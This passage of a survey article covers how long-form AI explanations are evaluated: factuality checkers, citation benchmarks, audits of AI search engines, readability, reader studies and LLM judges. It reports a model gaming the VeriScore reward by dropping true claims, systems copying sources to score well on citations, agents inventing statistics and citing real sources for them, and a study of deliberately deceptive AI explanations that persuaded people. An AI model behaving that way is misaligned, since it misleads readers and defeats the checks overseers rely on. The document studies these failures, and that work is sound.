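It is less certain that readers would get better explanations. VeriScore both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning which kinds of statements VeriScore accepts. If the checker rejects true claims that are hard to find online, the model may learn to omit them. An answer about stale bread might then keep the familiar facts about moisture and drop the explanation about starch. The five test sets didn't include ELI5, even though the training questions came from it.

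The gains from using VeriScore as a reward also look different from Amatya and colleagues' results. Luo and colleagues gained 6.4 points with this reward on Llama 3.1 8B, which FactGRPO barely improved. Longer training might explain the difference. But the same reward changed the Qwen models' averages by only −0.7 to +1.7 points, so the benefit may depend more on the model than on the reward.

### Why laboratories' rates can't be compared directly

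A laboratory that publishes a hallucination rate for its own model has to choose the prompts, the evidence and the scoring rules. Amatya and colleagues measured how much several of these choices matter:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Excluding irrelevant claims | Lowers the precision of long answers by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other factual prompts |
| Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results | Lowers precision by about 20 points and changes the ranking of models |
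| Changing the group of models used to set K | Can change F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers |
| Excluding answers that contain no claims, instead of giving them zero | Raises FAITH's precision on other factual prompts from 10% to 78% |
| Using a different model to grade short answers | Changes up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA |

Apart from FAITH's collapse into very short answers, these choices generally affected scores more than the training methods did. Even the same procedure gives somewhat different results when repeated. Two runs of VeriScore's claim extraction produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

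Access to documents improves scores much more on some prompts than on others. In Luo and colleagues' tests, giving Qwen3 8B external evidence raised its score on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, but on another set of prompts only from 71.2 to 73.2. A lab that tests its model with web search could therefore report far fewer errors than one that tests without it, even if the two models would be equally accurate under the same conditions.

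The two teams' results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much scores can differ. Both used VeriScore to grade biographies and a set of general factual prompts. Before any factuality training, Amatya and colleagues' version scored 37.0 and 61.5, while Luo and colleagues' scored 48.2 and 71.6. The gap has several possible causes, since Luo and colleagues had first trained the model to reason before answering and used GPT-5 to run VeriScore. It is about as large as the improvement from their new method. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates with every factuality score, and measuring relevance too. These measures would at least show when a model has raised its score by giving less information or adding filler.

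## Do the cited sources support the answer?

Claim-by-claim checkers have to search for evidence, which is slow and often inconclusive. If an answer cites its sources, a grader can instead read the cited pages and decide whether they support it. This measures grounding, not truth, as four sentences about stale bread show:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Bread can go stale without losing water," citing Mercer's article on staling | "Bread goes hard only because it dries out," citing a cooking site that gives this explanation |
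| Unsupported | "Starch becomes more orderly as bread ages," citing the forum's reply, which doesn't mention starch | "Bread stays soft in the fridge," citing the forum's reply, which doesn't mention fridges |

A citation check accepts both sentences in the top row, while a perfect fact check would accept both in the "True" column. A reader who follows the link to the cooking site will find a page that seems to confirm a mistake.

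### Did the system use its documents?

A system can retrieve a relevant page without using it in its answer. When Krishna and colleagues gave their system random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of the ones it had retrieved, volunteers showed little preference between the two sets of answers, and ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. When the system was set to vary its word choices more, volunteers favored the answers based on random paragraphs, by 37% to 31%.

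Because ROUGE-L and the volunteers' judgments were both unreliable, the researchers also compared the wording of the answers with that of the retrieved paragraphs. About 52% of the words in the ordinary answers appeared in those paragraphs, compared with 51% for answers based on random paragraphs, which the system wrote without seeing the retrieved ones. For nouns, names and numbers that weren't in the question, the figures were 34% and 32%. Most of the overlap therefore came from writing about the same topic, so shared wording is poor evidence that a system used a source.

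ELI5's repeated questions let the system ignore its retrieved documents and rely on memory. The researchers suggest another reason it ignored them. The forum replies it was trained on shared little wording with the retrieved paragraphs, so it may have learned not to use them.

The KILT leaderboard's combined score for searching and answering could not reveal this problem. For each question, it equals ROUGE-L if the system's top-ranked page is one that KILT's crowdworkers marked as evidence, and zero otherwise. Krishna and colleagues' system had a ROUGE-L of 23.2 on the test set and ranked a correct page first for 10.7% of questions, which gave it a combined score of 2.4, the highest at the time.

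This calculation never compares the answer with the page. A developer could submit one system's search results with another system's answers and still do well. The missing comparison matters less for factoid questions, because the right page often contains the answer word for word. Any system that answers from memory also gets a combined score of zero. BART, which didn't search, scored zero despite a ROUGE-L of 20.6, while RAG scored 1.7 with a ROUGE-L of 14.1.

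Krishna and colleagues recommend that every study of this kind include a test with random documents. Such a test can show that a system does not use its documents, but not which sentences in its answer the documents support.

### Checking each sentence against its citations

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that checks citations automatically. It includes 1,000 ELI5 questions and two sets of factoid questions. For the ELI5 questions, systems search 899 million passages of about 100 words each, taken from a filtered copy of Common Crawl that excludes Reddit. They then write an answer with up to three citations per sentence.

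ALCE calculates two citation scores:

citation recall = sentences whose citations fully support them ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that count ÷ all citations

A citation counts only if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence by itself and the other citations still support the sentence when it is removed.

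Suppose a system has three passages. Passage 1 explains that bread firms up mainly because of its starch, passage 2 reports that unwrapped bread loses water, and passage 3 is a recipe for bread pudding. The system writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread firms up mainly because of its starch. | 1 and 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Starch makes bread firmer, and an unwrapped loaf also loses water. | 1 and 2 | Yes, together | 1 and 2 |
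| Reheating softens stale bread. | 2 | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. The sentence about reheating is true, but it counts as unsupported because passage 2 doesn't mention reheating.

ALCE uses an entailment model called TRUE to check whether the passages a sentence cites support it. The model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first establishes the second. ALCE joins the cited passages and gives them to the model along with the sentence. The model outputs 1 if the passages support the sentence and 0 if they don't.

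The model has no output for partial support, so adding a good source can lower the precision score. Suppose the second sentence also cited passage 4, another good article about starch. Passages 1 and 4 would each support only half of the sentence, and the sentence would still be fully supported if either one were removed. ALCE would therefore count both as irrelevant, and the answer's precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.33. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalizes some partly supporting citations. They tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but it did poorly.

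To test the scores, the researchers had people grade answers from three systems. On the ELI5 questions, the average scores were close:

| System | Citation recall: people | Citation recall: ALCE | Citation precision: people | Citation precision: ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 59.7 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

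ALCE's individual verdicts were less reliable. Its agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision, and people agreed with only 66% of its decisions to flag a citation as irrelevant. ALCE is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether one citation is good.

The same people rated how helpful the ELI5 answers were. All three systems averaged 3.5 to 3.6 out of 5, although Vicuna's citations fully supported only 13% of its sentences. Helpfulness ratings evidently can't replace checking the citations.

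### Does the answer cover what the reference covers?

A system can get high citation scores by copying its sources. On one of ALCE's factoid datasets, Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. These answers scored nearly 99% on both citation measures but contained only 19% of the expected facts, compared with 40% for ChatGPT's answers.

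For ELI5, claim recall measures coverage. InstructGPT turns each reference answer into three short claims, and TRUE checks whether the system's answer supports each one. The score is the share of claims supported. Unlike ROUGE-L, claim recall clearly separates ChatGPT's answers from a copy of the top search result. ChatGPT scored 12.0 on claim recall and the copied passage scored 3.0, while their ROUGE-L scores were 20.6 and 19.1.

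The researchers checked 120 of the claims and judged 93% to be relevant and faithful to the reference. TRUE was correct 80% of the time about whether answers supported these claims. That accuracy may not be impressive, because if answers really cover only 10% to 20% of the claims, labeling every claim "not covered" would be correct at least as often.

Faults in the reference answer also affect claim recall. Gao and colleagues warn that three claims may not cover every valid answer to an open question. In one of their examples, the question is how people can tell whether a sound comes from in front or behind. One of the three claims, taken from the reference answer, is that they can't if the sound is directly ahead or directly behind. This is wrong, because the outer ear changes sounds from the two directions differently, which helps people tell them apart. An answer that explained this would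 lose a third of its score because it contradicts the incorrect claim.

### Results on ELI5

These are some of ALCE's ELI5 results, out of 100:

| System | Claim recall | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 11.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 18.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
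| GPT-4, 5 passages | 14.2 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 18.3 | 48.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, 5 passages | 12.8 | 38.3 | 37.9 |

ChatGPT covered more of the reference claims when it answered from memory than when it was given passages to read, but passages found afterwards rarely supported those answers. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted the models. ChatGPT may also have seen the forum's replies during training, and its answers from memory were somewhat longer (108 words versus 92), which left more room for the claims.

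Poor search seriously limited the answers. The top five passages supported only 9.6% of the reference claims, and the top 100 supported 31.8%. When the researchers chose the five passages that covered the most claims, ChatGPT's claim recall rose to 21.3, but its citation recall rose only to 57.8. Better search would therefore have improved coverage considerably, but over 40% of sentences would still have lacked full support.

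Choosing the best of four answers greatly improved the citation scores, but the choice was based on ALCE's citation recall, which is also one of those scores. In the human evaluation, citation recall rose by 10.2 points when measured with ALCE and 8.9 points when judged by people, so most of the improvement was real. Choosing answers this way did not improve claim recall.

### The first audit of AI search engines

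Liu, Zhang and Liang (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023) had people check whether the cited sources supported the answers of four commercial generative search engines in early 2023. The 1,450 queries included 150 older ELI5 questions from KILT and 150 new ones that the researchers submitted as soon as they appeared on the forum, before a search engine could find any replies.

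Their citation recall works like ALCE's, but their citation precision gives credit for partial support if a sentence's citations support it together and none does so alone. They required a citation for every statement about the world, even "The sky is blue", whereas WebGPT's raters had accepted common knowledge without one. Here are the ELI5 results, with older questions before the slash and new ones after it:

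| System | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 59.8% / 59.9% | 87.6% / 87.2% |
| NeevaAI | 66.6% / 61.6% | 75.7% / 73.8% |
| Perplexity | 64.8% / 58.1% | 64.9% / 66.3% |
| YouChat | 3.0% / 4.6% | 64.7% / 57.9% |
| Average | 48.5% / 46.0% | 73.2% / 71.3% |

Across all 1,450 queries, average citation recall was 51.5% and average citation precision was 74.5%. YouChat lowered the average recall because it seldom cited anything. Without it, recall would be 64% on older questions and 60% on new ones.

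Citation precision and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.96, although this comes from only four systems. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest helpfulness ratings, and YouChat had the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, since copied text usually matches its source but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution.

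### Have citations improved since 2023?

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. The results date from August 2025:

| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
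| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

These figures should be treated with caution. GPT-5 was both the default grader and the model behind the best system. The automatic verdicts on whether a source supported a statement correlated at only 0.62 with human judgments. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile, because if almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of its accurate citations must have been attached to statements graded as irrelevant.

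The ordinary search modes of Bing, Perplexity and You.com scored 40% to 68% on citation accuracy. In 2023, human graders had scored the same three companies' products at 64% to 90% on citation precision. The questions and graders differed, so the lower scores don't prove that citations got worse, but they give no evidence of improvement.

Other tests are more favorable. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper reports that the best system on DRACO, a benchmark of tasks from Perplexity users, scored only 65% for citation quality. It also notes that such benchmarks check whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the cited address exists.

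The largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), covers the summaries that Google shows above its search results. It collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the sources described a flight around it without entering orbit.

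The automatic checker matched people's verdicts on 98 of 100 claims, but the 89% is weak evidence about explanations. The researchers used trending searches, half of them about sports. "How" and "why" questions triggered a summary 84% and 73% of the time, yet they made up only 7% of the summaries in the sample. The checker also couldn't read social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims it marked as missing.

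The audits also define support differently:

| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, early 2023 | Sentences that their own citations fully support | 11–69% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, deep research and GPT-5 search, August 2025 | Relevant statements that any listed source supports | 3–88% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Claims that any cited page supports, even in broader terms | 89% |
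| Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Sentences needing a citation that their own citations support | 7–59% |

Accepting support from any page in the list is more lenient than requiring the right citation beside the sentence. Excluding uncited statements also affects the score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) identified 24,060 statements in Google's medical summaries but could score only 12,175 of them against a cited source. It reports uncited statements separately, whereas the 2023 audit would have counted them as failures.

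The best commercial systems probably support more of what they write with their cited sources than the best systems did in 2023, but how much more is unclear. Measuring the improvement would require asking current systems the 2023 questions and grading their answers by the 2023 rules.

### Where research agents lose their sources

The low scores in the last row of the table come from three open-source deep research systems. Each divides the work among several language models, called agents. Some summarize web pages, some combine the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. A fact or its citation can get lost at each handover.

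Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences back through these steps. They distinguish four errors:

- the agent adds something that its input doesn't support
- it relies on input that had no citation
- it uses cited input but leaves out the citation
- it keeps some of the necessary citations but not all

Their automatic method chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62.

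Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the samples. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three systems, the agent that combined several documents into notes made mistakes in 71% of sentences. But most errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the final errors were unsupported additions, and the rest were citation problems in which the information may have been correct but the reader couldn't trace it to a source.

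Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling it not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors were about four points, so chance could account for some of the gain. A separate score for report quality stayed about the same.

TrajectoryKit, the weakest system, often invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources. Its citation recall was 7.1%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, but their report quality scores were similar. A grader who didn't open the links could easily have missed the difference.

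### When the cited page is unreliable

An answer can get perfect citation scores even if its sources are wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's summaries were rated more credible than the other results on the first page, with an average of 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a source's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claims, so credibility and support need to be checked separately.

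Language models may have written some of the cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes an audit that put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that in an audit of this kind by Allaham and Diakopoulos, a detector labeled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated.

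AI-text detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. The larger concern is that several citations may look like independent confirmation when the pages all repeat the same popular belief.

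## What makes an explanation good, apart from being true?

An answer can pass every check on its claims and citations and still be useless to the person who asked. It may leave out a step, bury the main point or rely on terms the reader doesn't know. Researchers divide these qualities up differently, and the experts in the 2023 preference study named up to nine, but these six come up often:

| Quality | Question for the grader | In an answer about Oreos and bread |
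|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does it cover everything the question needs? | It explains both the Oreo and the bread |
| Coherence | Does each step follow from the last? | Starch softens in the oven before it stiffens on the shelf |
| Ease of understanding | Can the reader follow the wording? | It says "stiffens", not "undergoes retrogradation" |
| Fit to the reader's knowledge | Does it add something new and connect it with what the reader knows? | A baker may want the chemistry, while a child may need to hear what starch is |
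| Useful examples | Do the examples make the point clearer? | Stale bread softens when you reheat it |
| Concision | Is it free of repetition and filler? | It leaves out the history of the Oreo |

Completeness and ease of understanding often conflict. Answer B says that starch returns to a stiffer structure but doesn't explain how it lost that structure. A fuller answer would describe how oven heat breaks down the crystalline structure of raw starch, which would also explain why reheating softens stale bread. But someone who doesn't know what a crystalline structure is would find the fuller answer harder to follow, so which version is better depends on who asked.

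### What readability formulas measure

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from features a computer can count. One of the best known is Flesch Reading Ease, which dates from 1948. Higher scores mean easier text, and most texts score between 0 and 100:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Answer A has 28 words, 2 sentences and 35 syllables, so it scores 87, a US sixth-grade reading level. Answer B has 62 words, 4 sentences and 84 syllables, so it scores 76, a seventh-grade level. Answer A therefore counts as slightly easier to read, although it is less accurate.

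The formula uses word length to estimate how familiar a word is, which often fails. "Refrigerator" has five syllables, but nearly all adults know it. "Bread sets hard as its chains line up" contains only one-syllable words and scores 114, but it means little to someone who doesn't know that starch molecules are long chains. The formula also ignores word order, so a scrambled sentence gets the same score as the original.

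In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 crowdworkers without medical training read plain-language summaries of medical research. The language model's summaries scored as easier to read than the human-written ones on three readability formulas. But people answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries, which were also shorter. The size of this difference is uncertain because the comparison included responses from people who had failed attention checks.

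### Explanations for three kinds of reader

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He et al., 2025) tested whether language models can fit an explanation to its reader. GPT-4 generated about 30,000 "why" questions from 50 examples, such as "Why do leaves change color in fall?" The researchers removed duplicates and highly specialized questions, which left 13,392. GPT-4 then explained each one for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education.

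For 40 of the questions, the researchers also found explanations on the web. They took the elementary ones from the ELI5 forum, the high-school ones from blogs and pages for lay readers, and the graduate ones from research papers.

In the first human study, crowdworkers acting as educators read explanations without knowing the intended audience and chose the level each one suited. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority choice counted. GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions matched their intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 79% for the human-curated explanations and 33% expected from guessing.

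People judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level, whatever the intended audience. Some explanations meant for high-school readers seemed too advanced or too simple. One about why the brain is folded used the terms "sulci" and "gyri", and people placed it at graduate level. Another, about why the sun rises in the east, was so simple that people placed it at elementary level.

The human-curated explanations had an advantage in this test. Research papers and forum posts differ in style as well as difficulty, which makes their levels easier to guess. The researchers also selected the explanations themselves, knowing what the test would measure.

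Joshi and colleagues then applied automatic measures to the whole dataset. These are the averages for GPT-4:

| Intended reader | Sentences | Words outside the 2,000 most common | Flesch score | School level for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 4.6 | 43% | 53.8 | 10th to 12th grade |
| High school | 7.1 | 49% | 45.5 | College |
| Graduate | 8.5 | 55% | 34.7 | College |

The averages are in the right order, but even the elementary explanations scored at the level of the last years of high school. The researchers call this "interpretation collapse", because scores that differ statistically still correspond to nearly the same reading level. A small DeepSeek model hardly adapted, with average scores of 34.4, 34.6 and 31.0.

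The Flesch scores therefore showed the main problem, that the three versions were too similar. But the formula is a poor guide to a single explanation, because scores within each level typically varied by about 14 points, more than the gap between neighboring levels. Estimated reading time, which depends only on length, was more closely associated with people's judgments than the Flesch score (0.51 compared with 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1).

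The second human study asked people whether explanations were useful to them. The participants were adults with an elementary or high-school education, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to the reader and connected it to something the reader already knew. Readers who learned nothing new received a more advanced explanation, and those who couldn't connect the new concept to anything they knew received a simpler one.

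On average, the human-curated explanations were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, giving them an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of the questions. This is partly because many graduates already know the answers to questions such as why people sleep. The definition of "informative" also doesn't count clarifying a familiar idea. One reader said an explanation of day and night had helped refine their understanding, but it was counted as uninformative.

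Neither study had people check whether the explanations were true. One reader with an elementary education read in a GPT-4 explanation that tired people take in less oxygen and yawn to make up for it. In experiments in the 1980s, people who breathed pure oxygen yawned as often as before, which is evidence against this popular theory. The explanation still counted in the study as informative and well matched to the reader. The human studies also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

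### What people's choices reward

Another way to find out which qualities matter is to see which ones predict people's preferences. Jahan and colleagues sampled 5,074 pairs of answers and scored every answer on nine features. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how differences in the features change the odds that people prefer one answer:

log-odds of preferring answer 1 = sum of [weight × (answer 1's score − answer 2's score)] over the nine features

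| Feature | Weight | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | Language model |
| Completeness | 0.41 | Language model |
| Concision | 0.17 | Lexical density, a measure of how many words carry content |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | Language model, yes or no |
| Fluency | 0.09 | Language model |
| Factuality | 0.05 | VeriScore, run with a smaller model |
| Specificity | 0.04 | Model developed for company earnings calls |
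| Grammar | −0.04 | Grammar checker |
| Relevance | −0.31 | Language model |

If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that scores a point higher on coherence has a 64% chance of being preferred. The chance is 60% for a one-point lead in completeness and 51% for a one-point lead in factuality. The researchers rescaled continuous scores to run from 1 to 5, so one point of factuality is a quarter of the range.

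The negative weight for relevance shows why these numbers shouldn't be read too literally, since people probably don't dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but lose anyway. Alternatively, relevance may overlap with coherence and completeness, which would make it hard for the regression to separate their effects.

Factuality's low weight has two main possible explanations. People may reward answers that feel like good explanations and rarely notice whether they are true. Most of the preferences come from forum votes, and voters often can't check the facts. VeriScore may also have measured factuality badly. It wrongly rejects many true claims, and random errors in measuring a feature shrink that feature's weight.

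A rough calculation suggests that noise does not fully explain factuality's low weight of 0.05. In a regression with a single feature, random error reduces the weight in proportion to the share of the feature's variation that is error. If factuality's true weight were 0.41, the same as for completeness, about seven-eighths of the variation in its scores would have to be error to reduce the weight to 0.05. VeriScore is unreliable, but probably not to that extent. The calculation ignores overlap between features and differences in how widely they vary.

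Better data could separate the two explanations. Specialists could check the facts in a few hundred of the pairs, and the researchers could refit the regression using their verdicts. A much larger weight on accuracy would point to noise, while a weight still near zero would mean that people weren't responding to truth. Fitting the regression separately to votes and to experts' choices would show whether the voters are the reason for the low weight. The cleanest test would use pairs of answers that are identical except for one false statement, so that style couldn't affect the choice.

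### Do fluent but wrong explanations persuade people?

If people judge an explanation mostly by how it feels, a fluent falsehood should convince them, and experiments support this. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people news headlines or trivia statements. Participants rated how true each one seemed, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

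Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. For headlines, a wrong verdict misled people more when it came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when the stated reason didn't logically support the verdict. Coherence, which had the largest weight in Jahan and colleagues' regression, can therefore make a false explanation more dangerous.

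One of the paper's printed examples has its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange. The error suggests that even people designing a study of misinformation can accept a plausible falsehood.

Longer explanations also make readers too confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Their estimates improved when the wording reflected the model's own uncertainty.

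Experience with an unreliable system doesn't necessarily teach people to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, which in some groups had argued for the wrong answer every time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a helpful assistant far more than a consistently wrong one (67% of the time compared with 21%). Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. The assistants were following instructions to argue for a position, so they may have been more persuasive than a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake. But people who ask a chatbot for an explanation, such as why bread goes stale, also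 rarely find out whether the answer was correct.

### Should graders ask readers or test them?

Asking readers is the simplest way to find out whether an explanation is clear, but their answers can be too optimistic. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 crowdworkers read simplified ChatGPT answers with an average Flesch score of 70. Depending on the topic, 90% to 96% of them called the answer clear, but only 63% to 87% understood it correctly.

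Learners can also overrate how well explanations teach. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an online tutoring experiment in which people who knew little about the subject rated explanations as more effective than just seeing the correct answer, but the explanations didn't reliably improve learning. The paper suggests that beginners may lack the knowledge they need to use a detailed explanation.

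Ratings are sometimes related to test scores, but they are at best a weak guide to understanding. In Guo and colleagues' study, people who rated a summary one standard deviation higher on a quality such as coherence scored about four to five percentage points higher on the test. But *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.08 at most) between 50 people's ratings of health summaries and their test scores. With so few people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

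Average ratings and test scores can also improve together. Participants in Chan and colleagues' study read three expert-written summaries, then three that GPT-5.2 wrote after answering their questions. They rated the personalized summaries higher and scored higher on the tests, averaging 9.83 compared with 9.03. Everyone saw the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped, and asking questions may itself have improved understanding.

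A much larger study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller benefit. It randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by Google's Gemini. Simplification raised test accuracy from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 points on medical research texts. Those who read the simplified versions also felt more confident and found the task easier, though they still got more than half of the questions wrong.

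A test's questions determine what it measures. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) separately measures how well people feel they understand a topic, whether they know the facts, and whether they can apply them to practical situations. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) scores science news by subtracting readers' accuracy before reading from their accuracy afterwards, so the score excludes what they already knew.

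The stale-bread answers show why a test should ask readers to apply what they learned. If it asks what cause of staling the text gives, someone who has read Answer A can reply "losing water" and get full marks. A better question is whether bread will stay soft for ten days in a sealed bag. The correct answer is no, but Answer A implies yes. If 40% of people answered correctly before reading Answer A and 20% did afterwards, the explanation would have a knowledge gain of −20 points, however clear readers found it.

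*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines an illusion of understanding as believing that an explanation is correct and that one has understood it, when at least one of these beliefs is wrong. A person who follows Answer A perfectly and believes it would have this illusion.

Testing takes a lot of work, because each topic needs its own questions and readers who don't already know the answers. Guidroz and colleagues wrote only two questions for each of 31 texts. Language models could stand in for the readers, but *KnowledgeGain* warns that a model told to act like an average student may still work out the correct answer from hints in the wording. The paper proposes making the simulated reader answer from a limited memory of the text instead of the text itself.

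### Should truth and clarity share one score?

The main argument for separate scores is that improving one quality can damage the other, so a single score could stay the same while both changed a lot. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of each reader, its summaries met 55% of readers' requests for extra help, such as definitions or background, up from 33%. But medical literature supported 51% of its added explanations, down from 64%. The researchers checked only five short excerpts, so some unsupported explanations may have been true. *FactPICO* (2024) found a similar trade-off between simplicity and factuality in summaries of medical trials.

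A combined score also has to weigh truth against clarity. While developing their simplification system, Guidroz and colleagues used a readability rating from 1 to 10 and subtracted penalties for errors. They chose the penalties by judgment, subtracting 0.4 points for each invented false statement. A rewrite that gained one point of readability but added two such statements would therefore score 0.2 points higher.

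Learning from people's preferences how much to weigh factuality against other qualities could give worse results, though it might seem more objective. With Jahan and colleagues' weights, one point of coherence adds almost three times as much to the total score as the full range of factuality scores. A system trained to maximize that total would gain little by being accurate.

Adding the two scores together has another problem, because clarity always increases the total even though it can make a false explanation more harmful. The main concern in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines AI feedback on statistics exams, is convincingly worded but wrong explanations, since students may absorb them without noticing. If the same mistake were explained unclearly, a student might look elsewhere.

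One overall score still has practical uses. A developer choosing between two systems has to weigh truth against clarity, and a published formula makes that weighting visible. Many training methods also need a single number to maximize. Separate ratings may also overlap. Chan and colleagues' participants rated summaries on nine qualities, and those who rated a summary highly on one tended to rate it highly on the others. Measuring truth and clarity separately therefore requires a different method for each, such as checking claims against evidence for truth and testing readers' understanding for clarity.

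An overall score can keep clarity from making up for serious inaccuracy by requiring a minimum level of accuracy before clarity counts. Someone would still have to set that minimum and decide whether a false aside is as serious as a false account of the main cause.

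## Can a language model do the grading?

Several of the measures described so far rely on a language model's judgments. An LLM judge does all of the grading, reading an answer and scoring it according to written instructions. It is much cheaper and faster than a specialist, and unlike ROUGE-L, it can grade accuracy and clarity separately.

Judges usually work in one of three ways. Here is a short prompt for each, which would follow the question about Oreos and bread:

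| Set-up | Specimen prompt |
|---|---|
| Score one answer | "Explain briefly what is right and wrong with this answer. Then rate its accuracy and its completeness from 1 to 5." |
| Choose between two | "Which answer explains this better? Give a reason, then reply A, B or tie." |
| Check against a rubric | "Reply yes or no to each point. Does the answer say that (1) an Oreo takes in water from the air, (2) starch makes bread firmer, (3) bread can harden in a sealed bag?" |

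On this rubric, Answer A meets one of the three points and Answer B meets all three.

Scores for single answers are easy to average, but a language model may use the scale differently from people. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of GPT-4o's scores were around 3, while most human scores were around 5. Having the model choose between two answers avoids this problem, but the order of the answers can affect its choice. Grading with a rubric shows what an answer lacks, but someone has to write the rubric.

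The prompt's wording also matters. Xian and colleagues built prompts from four parts: the task, a description of the data, the output format and the grading criteria. A prompt with all four raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings by an average of 11.7 points on a 100-point scale. Without the criteria, the gain was 5.5 points. No arrangement worked best for every model's answers.

### Where rubrics come from

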